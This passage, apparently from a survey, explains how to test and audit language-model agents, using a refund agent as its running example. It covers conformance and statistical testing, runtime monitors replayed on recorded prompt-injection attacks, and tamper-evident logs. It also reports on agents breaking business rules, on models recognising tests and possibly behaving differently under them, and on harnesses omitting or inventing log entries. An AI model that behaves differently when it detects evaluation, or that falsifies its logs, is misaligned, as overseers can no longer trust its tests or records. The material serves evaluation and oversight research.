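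In an axiomatic semantics, the precondition selects the test cases and the postcondition determines whether the results are correct. *Property-based testing*, which began with the QuickCheck tool in 2000, automates this by generating random inputs and checking a property on each. For the refund guard, the inputs would be random amounts, approval states and model replies. The property would be "if the agent paid, the order was approved or the amount was at most $100", which a guard with its limit mistyped as $1,000 would soon violate.

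Like Ding and colleagues' contracts, the property should not come from the code under test. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) cites an experiment by Haeri and Ghelichi on small Python functions. In that experiment, a language model wrote effective tests when it had an explicit specification, but tended to treat bugs as intended behaviour when it had read the code.

### Conformance on the refund agent

*Conformance testing* compares an agent's visible behaviour with a transition system that describes what it may do. In Jan Tretmans's version, called *ioco* (input-output conformance), an implementation i conforms to a specification s if

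out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ)

for every sequence of events σ that s allows. In words, whatever the agent might do next must be something the specification permits at that point. Silence counts as an output too, so a specification can require the agent to wait, or forbid it to.

For the $150 order, the inputs are the customer's request and the manager's answers. The specification could be this table:

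| Events so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| Request | Ask, stop |
| Request, ask | Silence |
| Request, ask, refused | Ask, stop |
| Request, ask, granted | Refund, stop |

An agent that refunds at once fails on the first row. An agent that hangs after the manager agrees fails on the last row, because the specification doesn't permit silence there. An agent that stops at once always conforms, because an implementation may leave out behaviour that the specification allows, as *Talking quiescence* (2012) explains. The relation also doesn't restrict what an agent does after an input that the specification omits. If the manager replies "Approved up to $100" and the agent pays $150, this table gives no grounds for failing the agent.

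A tester has to choose a time limit to detect silence, and a slow model call may exceed it. The theory also assumes that the implementation accepts every input at any time, which *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) calls the *testing hypothesis*. A harness that drops a manager's message while waiting for the model would violate this assumption.

A bigger difficulty for language models is that ioco covers every possible output, however improbable. Almost every unguarded language-model agent therefore fails to conform, even one that would breach the rule only once in a billion runs. A single observed breach proves non-conformance, which no number of clean runs can rule out. To know how often the agent breaks the rule, the tester has to estimate a probability.

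### Comparing runs when nobody knows the right answer

T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed *metamorphic testing* in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown. As *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains, a tester may not know the right answer for one input but often knows how changing the input should affect the answer. It may be unclear whether a complaint deserves a refund, but changing the customer's name should not affect the decision. Testers can use this method to check the hyperproperties introduced earlier.

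*ReliabilityBench* (2026) adapts the idea to agents by comparing final states instead of wording. If two descriptions of a task should lead to the same booked meeting, the agent passes if both result in that meeting, whatever steps it took. This is sensible for a booking, but it would miss the refund agent's breach, which shows only in the steps the agent took.

With a random policy, the tester has to compare frequencies. Suppose an agent refunds 60 of 100 orders under one name and 50 of 100 under another. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 orders under each name and the same refund rates, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. An agent can pass this test and still make errors that affect both names equally, such as refunding every order.

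### How many runs a claim needs

*Statistical model checking* estimates the probability of a property by running a system many times and checking each run, for example with the approval monitor. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs. To estimate any rate within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the number of runs needed. A tester who sees no violations and only wants an upper limit on the violation rate can use a simpler formula. An agent with violation rate p passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n, so the tester can rule out every p for which this probability is below 5%.

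| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many runs estimate a rate within 0.01 at 95% confidence? | ln(40) / 0.0002 | 18,445 |
| What rate could 300 clean runs still hide, at 95% confidence? | 1 − 0.05^(1/300) | About 1% |
| How many clean runs rule out a rate of one in 10,000? | ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) | About 30,000 |
| How often does the refund agent, with its breach rate of 2/13, pass 20 runs? | (11/13)^20 | About 3.5% |

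All four answers assume that the runs are independent and come from the distribution the agent meets in deployment. For the 18,445 runs, that means drawing orders, customers and managers' answers in their real proportions and resetting the environment each time. The numbers of clean runs, 300 and 30,000, must also be fixed in advance, because a tester who discards every batch with a breach and starts again will eventually get a clean one.

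The 3.5% figure is based on a manager who grants half of all requests. If the simulated manager always agrees, the breach rate falls to 0.1 and all 20 runs are clean about 12% of the time, so the test results look better even though the policy is the same.

Testers can often stop earlier with a *sequential* test, which *AgentAssay* (2026) uses for agents. Suppose a shop wants to distinguish a breach rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100, with a 5% chance of error either way. It keeps a score that starts at 0, adding ln(10), or about 2.30, for each breach and subtracting 0.009 for each clean run. The test ends when the score reaches 2.94 or −2.94. The shop accepts the lower rate after 326 runs without a breach, or the higher rate after two breaches within the first 185 runs. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average if the true rate is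 one of the two.

Even so, language models make the runs slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applied statistical model checking to a simulation in which a single agent consulted a language model. Twenty simulations, each with 61 language model calls, took 8,917 seconds in total, compared with about two seconds for the original version, which had no language model. At that speed, 18,445 simulations would take about 95 days on the same machine.

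### Searching for faults in trained policies

Timo Gros and colleagues combined statistical model checking with trained networks in a method called *deep statistical model checking*. A formal model describes the task, the network chooses each action, and a model checker runs the two together without examining the network's internals. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method requires an executable formal model of the task.

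Gros and colleagues tested it on Racetrack, a game in which a car on a grid must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. Each attempt to accelerate failed with probability 0.2. For every starting square, they estimated the probability of a crash to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest track, but on two larger ones it exceeded 0.5 over substantial areas.

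The analysis also found a fault that was not visible in the training statistics. Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, the network's average reward rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal from one area near the start fell below 0.25. The number of runs per starting square barely grew with map size, even for models with almost 150 million states.

A car that starts at high speed in front of a wall will crash whatever the network does, so a crash alone doesn't show that the network chose badly. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022) therefore count a state as a bug only if another policy would do better from there. Deciding this exactly would require solving the planning problem, so they use bounds. If the policy needs nine steps, the state is a bug when a planner finds a route of six, and it isn't when a calculation shows that every route takes at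 least nine. If neither happens, the state remains undecided. They search for bugs with random walks that favour unfamiliar states and states where the policy performs poorly, and these walks found bugs better than uninformed ones did.

A comparison between states can sometimes settle the matter without a planner. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* pairs a state with an easier one. If the policy does worse on the easier state, it has a bug there, because it could have done at least as well. For example, a refund is easier to complete once a manager has approved it. An agent that completes the refund from "no approval" but gives up when the approval is already on file must be making a mistake in the second case. (If the policy is random, this again requires a comparison of frequencies.)

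### Rules as tests for language-model agents

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies pre- and postconditions to customer-service agents. The tool collects rules from the system prompt, the tool definitions and general knowledge of the business supplied by a language model. It writes each rule in the form *Given, When, Then*: given these conditions, when the customer makes this request, the agent must, may or must not take this action.

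One rule can yield several tests. For example, a rule that allows a refund if the order is approved or the amount is at most $100 has two permitted cases and one forbidden case, in which both conditions fail. A tester who checked only for "no approval" might choose an $80 order, which the rule permits, and so miss the forbidden case. For each case, the tool finds or creates suitable records, simulates a customer, and checks the messages, tool calls and database changes. Code does most of the checking, and a language model judges the rest.

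Quan and colleagues derived 551 rules for the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench and judged 88% of them correct. They could turn 504 of the 551 into tests. When the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the results depended heavily on how the simulated customers behaved.

| Simulated customers | Runs | Rules violated | Runs with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 504 | 6 | 1.2% |
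| Varied, with tactics chosen at random | 1,512 | 84 | 6.9% |
| Varied, with tactics chosen by past success | 1,512 | 89 | 7.7% |

The tactics include agreeing before the agent has listed the details, narrowly failing to meet a condition, and asking for a change to somebody else's booking. In one case, a customer asked to add a bag to another person's reservation, and the agent added it and charged the other person's card. The extra runs explain part of the increase in violated rules, but the share of runs with a fault also rose more than fivefold. Choosing tactics by past success worked little better than choosing them at random.

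Comparing only final states would have missed about 60% of the faulty runs. Half of the rules this model violated appeared in neither the prompt nor the tool definitions. Because the agent had never received these rules, Quan and colleagues treat such faults as defects of the whole agent, which the shop should repair by stating the rule or enforcing it in a tool.

The agent may still often break a rule that passed these tests. Each rule had only three runs, and an agent that breaks a rule one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing three independent runs. The tool also tests one rule at a time, and most of the faults that it missed but other methods found arose in conversations with several goals.

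The judge can also be wrong. When Quan and colleagues reviewed reported violations by hand, they confirmed 161 of 195 (83%) from their own tool, 93 of 200 from the tool IntellAgent, 7 of 28 from τ²-bench's own tasks and 16 of 281 from the tool MANTRA. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MANTRA because the reviewers did not count stopping to ask a question as a fault, and MANTRA's agent has no customer to consult. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) proposes testing the judges. Its researchers planted seven kinds of defect in the scoring code of two benchmark domains and one artificial domain, and their eight checks detected every kind in all three.

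### Proving that a fault is reachable

*Incorrectness logic* proves that a program can reach a fault, whereas a test reveals the fault by producing it. Edsko de Vries and Vasileios Koutavas introduced the underlying idea in 2011 as "reverse Hoare logic", and Peter O'Hearn developed it into a theory of bug-finding. A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that every result of running C from P lies in Q. The incorrectness triple [P] C [Q] means that every state in Q is the result of running C from some state in P, so if Q describes a breach, a proof of the triple is never a false alarm.

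For the unguarded refund agent, we can prove

[amount = 150, approved = no, paid = no] one pass of the loop [amount = 150, approved = no, paid = yes].

The proof uses a reply that parses as a refund and follows that branch to the payment. It can ignore the other branches because the logic's consequence rule permits dropping results, whereas Hoare's permits adding them. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) gives a version of the rules in which a proof can follow a loop for a chosen number of passes. One pass is enough here, so the proof needs no loop invariant. Once the programmer adds the guard, this order can no longer reach the payment branch, so the proof becomes impossible.

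Proving some faults requires a stronger logic. *An Under-Approximate Relational Logic* (2020) presents one for violations that appear only when two runs are compared, such as a decision that depends on the customer's name. *Mizzle* (2026) presents one for programs whose parts run at the same time and uses it to certify bugs that AI agents report. For the earlier example of two simultaneous $75 payments, such a proof would give the order of events that lets both through.

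These proofs don't show that a language-model agent will ever take the action they prove possible. The refund proof permits any reply from the model, so it establishes only that nothing in the harness prevents the payment. Weng and colleagues, for example, could not trigger all the defects they had found in agents' code. A recorded run does show what the model can do, because it contains a reply the model actually gave.

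### Different answers at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, the same prompt may get different replies. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds the network's numbers. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting difference in the last digit can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

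*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found differences even when requests ran one at a time instead of in batches, depending on whether the server reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A borderline refund decision is therefore more likely to change between runs than a clear one.

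Operators can remove the variation, but doing so lowers throughput. Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B by fixing the order of additions, which reduced throughput by about 61.5% according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput when just one request in a batch required deterministic output.

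The variation prevents exact replay but is usually too small to make repeated runs independent samples. If a tester runs one order 300 times at temperature zero, most runs may be copies of each other, and 300 clean results are weak evidence about any other order.

### Models that change after the test

Providers can update a model's weights, safety rules and serving software without changing the address or version name that customers use. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one service. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that customers may not receive the model described in the compliance documents. Thirty thousand runs without a breach before an update therefore place no upper limit on the breach rate after it.

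A shop can keep its rules and repeat the tests when the model behind its agent changes. Quan and colleagues' results suggest that it should, because the same agents violated 89 rules with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 with Qwen-3.8-Flash. But a short round of tests is likely to miss a small change. If an update raises the breach rate from zero to one in 1,000, there is about a 74% chance that 300 new runs will contain no breaches.

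### Inputs that an opponent chooses

In an abstract for the conference FormaliSE (2020), Corina Păsăreanu warned that statistical methods may underestimate the effect of improbable inputs that lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a sentence always makes the refund agent pay, and one honest customer in a million writes it. A test of 30,000 runs with typical customers has a 97% chance of missing it. Like a surrogate's measured fidelity, the test's estimate of the failure rate no longer holds once dishonest customers learn the sentence. The tester therefore has to search for such inputs deliberately, and a search that finds none doesn't put a numerical bound on the risk.

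### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use, using 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen real case. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors.

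These scores measure how well models can recognise a test, not how they use that ability. The question put to the models mentions or hints at testing, and the real cases come from public collections that may not resemble a shop's traffic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids asking the question by using the models' internal activity instead, which distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models examined (AUROC above 0.7).

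The evidence that models act on this knowledge is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%, and a 2026 study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing the internal activity linked to test awareness also changed safety-related behaviour. Test awareness can improve behaviour, but a model may also behave worse if it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences.

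If a model recognises 80% of tests and never breaches the rule when it does, only one test run in five reflects its real behaviour. 300 clean runs then put an upper limit of about 5% on the real breach rate, instead of 1%. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs sets any limit, and the shop would have to rely on a guard or on recorded production runs.

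## Auditing deployed agents from their logs

Recorded production runs avoid the problem of models that recognise a test, because the customers and managers in them are real. An audit can establish that these runs complied with the rule set, but not that the policy will always comply, since the log holds only a sample of the histories the agent might encounter. As with test runs, a month without a breach only puts an upper limit on the breach rate, and that limit applies to the next month only if the agent and its environment stay the same.

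An audit is useful even for an agent with a proven guard, because it can reveal a run in which the deployed harness did something the modelled harness could not do.

### Stating a claim that records can settle

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check a claim such as "a person approves every external email" until it specifies four things: the rule and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict from those records. For the refund agent, the claim could be "Every refund above $100 that the agent paid in March had an earlier approval for the same order, as version 3 of the refund rules requires". The records would be the logs of the agent, the approval system and the payment service.

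Zhao allows three verdicts. The records *support* the claim if they show that they captured every relevant action and that each one complied. They *contradict* it if they establish one violation. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor reports which record is missing.

### From events to a verdict

The audit itself has four steps:

1. Collect the events of each run and put them in order.
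2. Map each event to a term in the formula. The call `issue_refund(order=17, amount=150)` becomes `refund(17, 150)`.
3. Evaluate the formula on the resulting trace with a monitor.
4. For each violation, return the shortest part of the trace, counted from its start, that already breaks the rule.

For the approval rule, this prefix ends with the unapproved refund, and a reviewer can confirm the violation without reading further. For a liveness rule, such as one that requires a confirmation after every refund, the evidence is the whole finished run. The approval monitor stays in the state "violated" after an order's first breach, so an auditor who wants to count breaches has to evaluate the rule separately for each refund.

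Errors in the log can reverse the verdict in either direction. Both runs below concern the $150 order.

| What happened | What the log contains | Monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, granted, refund | Ask, refund | Violated |
| Ask, refused, refund | Ask, refused | Satisfied |

In the first run, the log omits the manager's approval, so a compliant agent appears noncompliant. In the second, it omits the refund, so a real violation goes undetected. The monitor evaluates the formula correctly both times, but it treats every event missing from the log as one that never happened.

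An auditor who knows that the log doesn't record approvals should instead call the first run undecidable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, no number of other entries can settle whether the rule was followed.

### A replay of recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to runs that other researchers had already published. The study ran no agents itself, so its results measure how well a monitor evaluates existing traces, not how an agent would react to being blocked.

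They wrote five general rules in a metric temporal logic with quantifiers over data. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: destroying something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing a setting or operating a device. In the notation used earlier, the first rule is

```
for every action a:  G ( destructive(a)  implies  O approved(a) )
```

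A program classified each tool call by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name. The monitor MonPoly then checked the formulas. The data included AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o and 483 attack chains from STAC, a benchmark in which calls that look harmless individually combine into an attack. The data also included R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

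| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains, at the harmful last step | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, harmless runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

MonPoly, its formally verified version VeriMon, the independently developed DejaVu, and the researchers' own program all flagged the same 347 STAC chains. The agreement is strong evidence that the monitors evaluated the formulas correctly. It doesn't test the mapping from tool names to terms, because all four used the same mapped events.

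The mapping contained errors. The program's list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". It therefore counted calls such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals, and these suppressed later alarms. Correcting the approval words raised detection in AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Kekatos and colleagues also labelled 54 tools by hand, and the corrected program fully matched their labels on 47. With other reasonable mappings, between 69.0% and 79.9% of successful AgentDojo attacks were flagged, as were between 26.0% and 43.9% of harmless runs.

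### Why harmless runs raised alarms

The false alarms were worst in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so every payment violated the payment rule, whether the user or an attacker had asked for it, and so the temporal formula did no better than a list of risky tool names would have. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, the rules flagged only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

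An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes before the harm is done. In 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule violation raised an alarm before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 17.7% the first alarm came at that call, and in 29.9% none came. Some of the early alarms were probably coincidental, since a legitimate payment earlier in the run would also have triggered one. In STAC, an alarm came before the last step in only 11.8% of chains.

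Rules that follow data from one event to the next were more precise. Suppose a bank's agent reads an invoice and pays it. In a legitimate run, the payee already appears in the account's past transactions, whereas in an attacked run, the payee's account number appears only in the text of an email. The payment call looks the same in both runs, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote one rule that flags only payments to unknown payees and another that flags only emails to unknown recipients.

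| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office tasks: any data sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office tasks: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

These rates are for single rules, so they differ from the earlier banking figures, which count an alarm from any of the five rules. The gains are uncertain because there were so few harmless runs. Pooling runs from all the models in AgentDojo's collection gives a better estimate. The narrower rules cleared about 11% of harmless banking runs (75 of 700) and 3% of harmless office runs (37 of 1,376). When Kekatos and colleagues put both narrower rules into the full set of five, the share of harmless runs flagged across all task areas fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because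 many of these runs also broke another rule.

Checks of this kind fail if outsiders can write what the log treats as fact.

### What the logs would have to record

Kekatos and colleagues conclude that information missing from the logs, not the logic, limited the rules' precision. Temporal logic can easily express "a manager approved this payment within the last 24 hours", but none of the three log collections has real timestamps. Explicit approvals appear in no AgentDojo runs, 1.2% of STAC chains and 0.4% of R-Judge records.

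A new log field would not be enough for AgentDojo, where the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. By contrast, in 52.5% of 1,980 runs from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. The lack of approvals is therefore a feature of the attack collections, not of agent traces in general.

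The evidence clearly shows why the general rules behaved like a list of risky tools. It doesn't establish how precise the rules would be with better logs, because τ-bench has no labelled attacks to measure this with. Even with better logs, some attacks would go undetected, because in about 29% of the STAC cases the harm lies in what a text means, which these formulas can't judge.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every log entry have twelve fields. The right-hand column gives a possible use of each in a refund audit.

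| Field | Use for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Whether the approval had lapsed |
| `actor` | Whether the agent, a manager or a customer acted |
| `tool`, `action` | Which tool ran and what it did |
| `object` | The order concerned |
| `recipient` | The account that received the money |
| `source` | Where the account number came from |
| `approval_id` | Which approval covers the refund |
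| `session_id` | Which run the event belongs to |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The total refunded on the order before and after |
| `trust_domain` | Whether the information came from the shop's own systems or from outside |

Most of these are easy to record, because the harness has the information when it calls the tool. The list has no separate field for the amount, which the $100 rule needs. Zhao finds a similar gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as the recipient.

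### Which agent produced the trace

The twelve fields also don't identify the version of the agent. Suppose the unguarded refund agent handles 1,000 orders and breaches the rule in 154 of them. An engineer then adds a guard, and the agent handles the next 1,000 orders without a breach. Without the version in the log, the auditor reports a breach rate of 7.7%, when the rate was 15.4% for the first version and zero for the second.

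Each trace should therefore identify the model, its settings, the prompt, the harness, the tool definitions and the rule set in force. The rule set matters because rules can change, and a $150 refund that was a breach in March may be allowed in April. Zhao asks auditors to check the identifiers in the run record against the documented versions, including those of approval gates. Current guidance is little help here. A draft documentation template from NIST, the US standards institute, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for a guard.

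A *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can identify most of these parts exactly. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system that puts a run's model calls, tool calls, approvals and software environment in one record and identifies prompts, tools and other components by version and hash. The auditor also needs the files themselves, because a hash doesn't reveal what a prompt contained. For a hosted model, the shop can usually log only the name the provider reports, which may stay the same after the provider updates the model.

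NovaFabric never makes the agent wait for the recorder, so it may drop events when its storage is full. A shop might prefer a harness that issues a refund only after storing the log entry.

### Tamper-evident records

A *hash chain* makes later changes to a log detectable. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, each entry n stores a hash computed from the previous entry's hash, its own number and its contents:

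hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n − 1), n, contents of entry n ).

If someone edits an entry, its stored hash no longer matches its contents, and a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering. Personal data can also be erased without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover fingerprints of the sensitive contents instead of the contents.

Anyone who can rewrite the entire log can also recompute every hash, so an outside party has to keep a copy of the latest hash to detect the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that if the operator runs an append-only log, the auditor still has to trust the operator. Digital signatures have a similar limit, since a person who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and checking the signature will not reveal that the record is false.

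A chain also can't show that an entry was true or complete when the harness wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence to the log in 14 others. All 28 logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check. Omissions also occur without sabotage. When a model sends several tool calls at once, the coding harness SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, calls were missing from the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with one model.

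Zhao gives a short proof that no analysis of the agent's log alone can solve this problem. The proof compares two possible versions of March. In the first, the agent pays two approved refunds. In the second, it also pays an unapproved one and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical, but the claim is true in the first version and false in the second. A method that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both, so if it is sound, it can only return "undecidable".

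In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the log. The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor the harness can write. Dai and colleagues used a separate process to log the traffic between harness and model, and the harness's effects on its environment. They then checked this record and the harness's log against each other. On 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. The test covered three harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the second log, although in this test the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls matched that log exactly.

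A shop already keeps a second record of its most important events. The payment service's log would show the refund missing from the second run in the earlier table, and the approval system's log would show that the refund in the first run was approved. An auditor can contradict the claim with one authenticated refund and an approval log complete enough to show that no approval existed. Supporting the claim requires evidence that every refund passed through the payment service.

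Zhao illustrates the difference with invented records of an agent that sends emails. One email was a violation because the authorisation server's complete log contained no approval for it, even though the agent's chat window showed a confirmation. The verdict on a second email was undecidable because the server had lost its log for that hour. A third email appeared only in the mail gateway's log, under an account that people could also use, so nobody could tell whether the agent had sent it.

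### Replaying a run

Rerunning an agent may not show an auditor how it reached a disputed refund, because a live model may produce different outputs from the same prompts. If the provider has retired the model, the auditor can't run it at all.

Using stored model replies avoids both problems. NovaFabric has a replay mode that feeds these replies to the harness, and in ten test scenarios it made no calls to a live model. But only two of the ten workloads that used tools finished, because the system didn't yet substitute stored tool results. That substitution is essential for the refund agent, since a replay that called the real payment service could pay the customer again.

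Such a replay checks only the harness, as a test with fixed replies does. To show that the model gave the recorded replies, the auditor needs a second record, such as the provider's.

### Why actions are stronger evidence than stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a log may contain the sentence "The manager has approved this, so I will issue the refund". This is evidence that the model wrote those words, but it doesn't establish that a manager approved anything or that the model's belief caused the refund. The payment service's record is stronger evidence, because it comes from a separate system and others can check the refund's effect. NovaFabric therefore treats an agent's reports about its reasoning as a different kind of evidence from its observed actions.

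Readers of a log easily confuse an agent's own statements with independent evidence. Dai and colleagues had three models examine agents' logs, cite passages as evidence, and label which passages had support beyond the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of passages with such support by 18 to 55 percentage points. An agent's stated reasons can still help an investigator decide where to look. But to check a formula about approvals and refunds, the auditor should take the approval from the approval system and the refund from the payment service.

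### What Article 12 requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires that *high-risk* AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let organisations that use the system monitor its operation.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, there are now two dates:

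- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems embedded in products that EU safety legislation covers.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An ordinary shop's refund agent probably isn't, while an agent that screens job applicants may well be.

Article 12 is much less specific than a formal audit requires. It requires logs that can record relevant events, but it doesn't specify which fields they must generally contain, who must write them, or which records would settle a particular claim, and it doesn't require a tamper-evident format. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises these as the time of use, the database searched, the data that matched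 and the people who verified the result.

Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage, and a European one was awaiting approval. Until such standards specify more, an operator could log every tool call under Article 12 without recording which action each approval covered. An auditor then couldn't tell from the log whether the agent had followed an approval rule.
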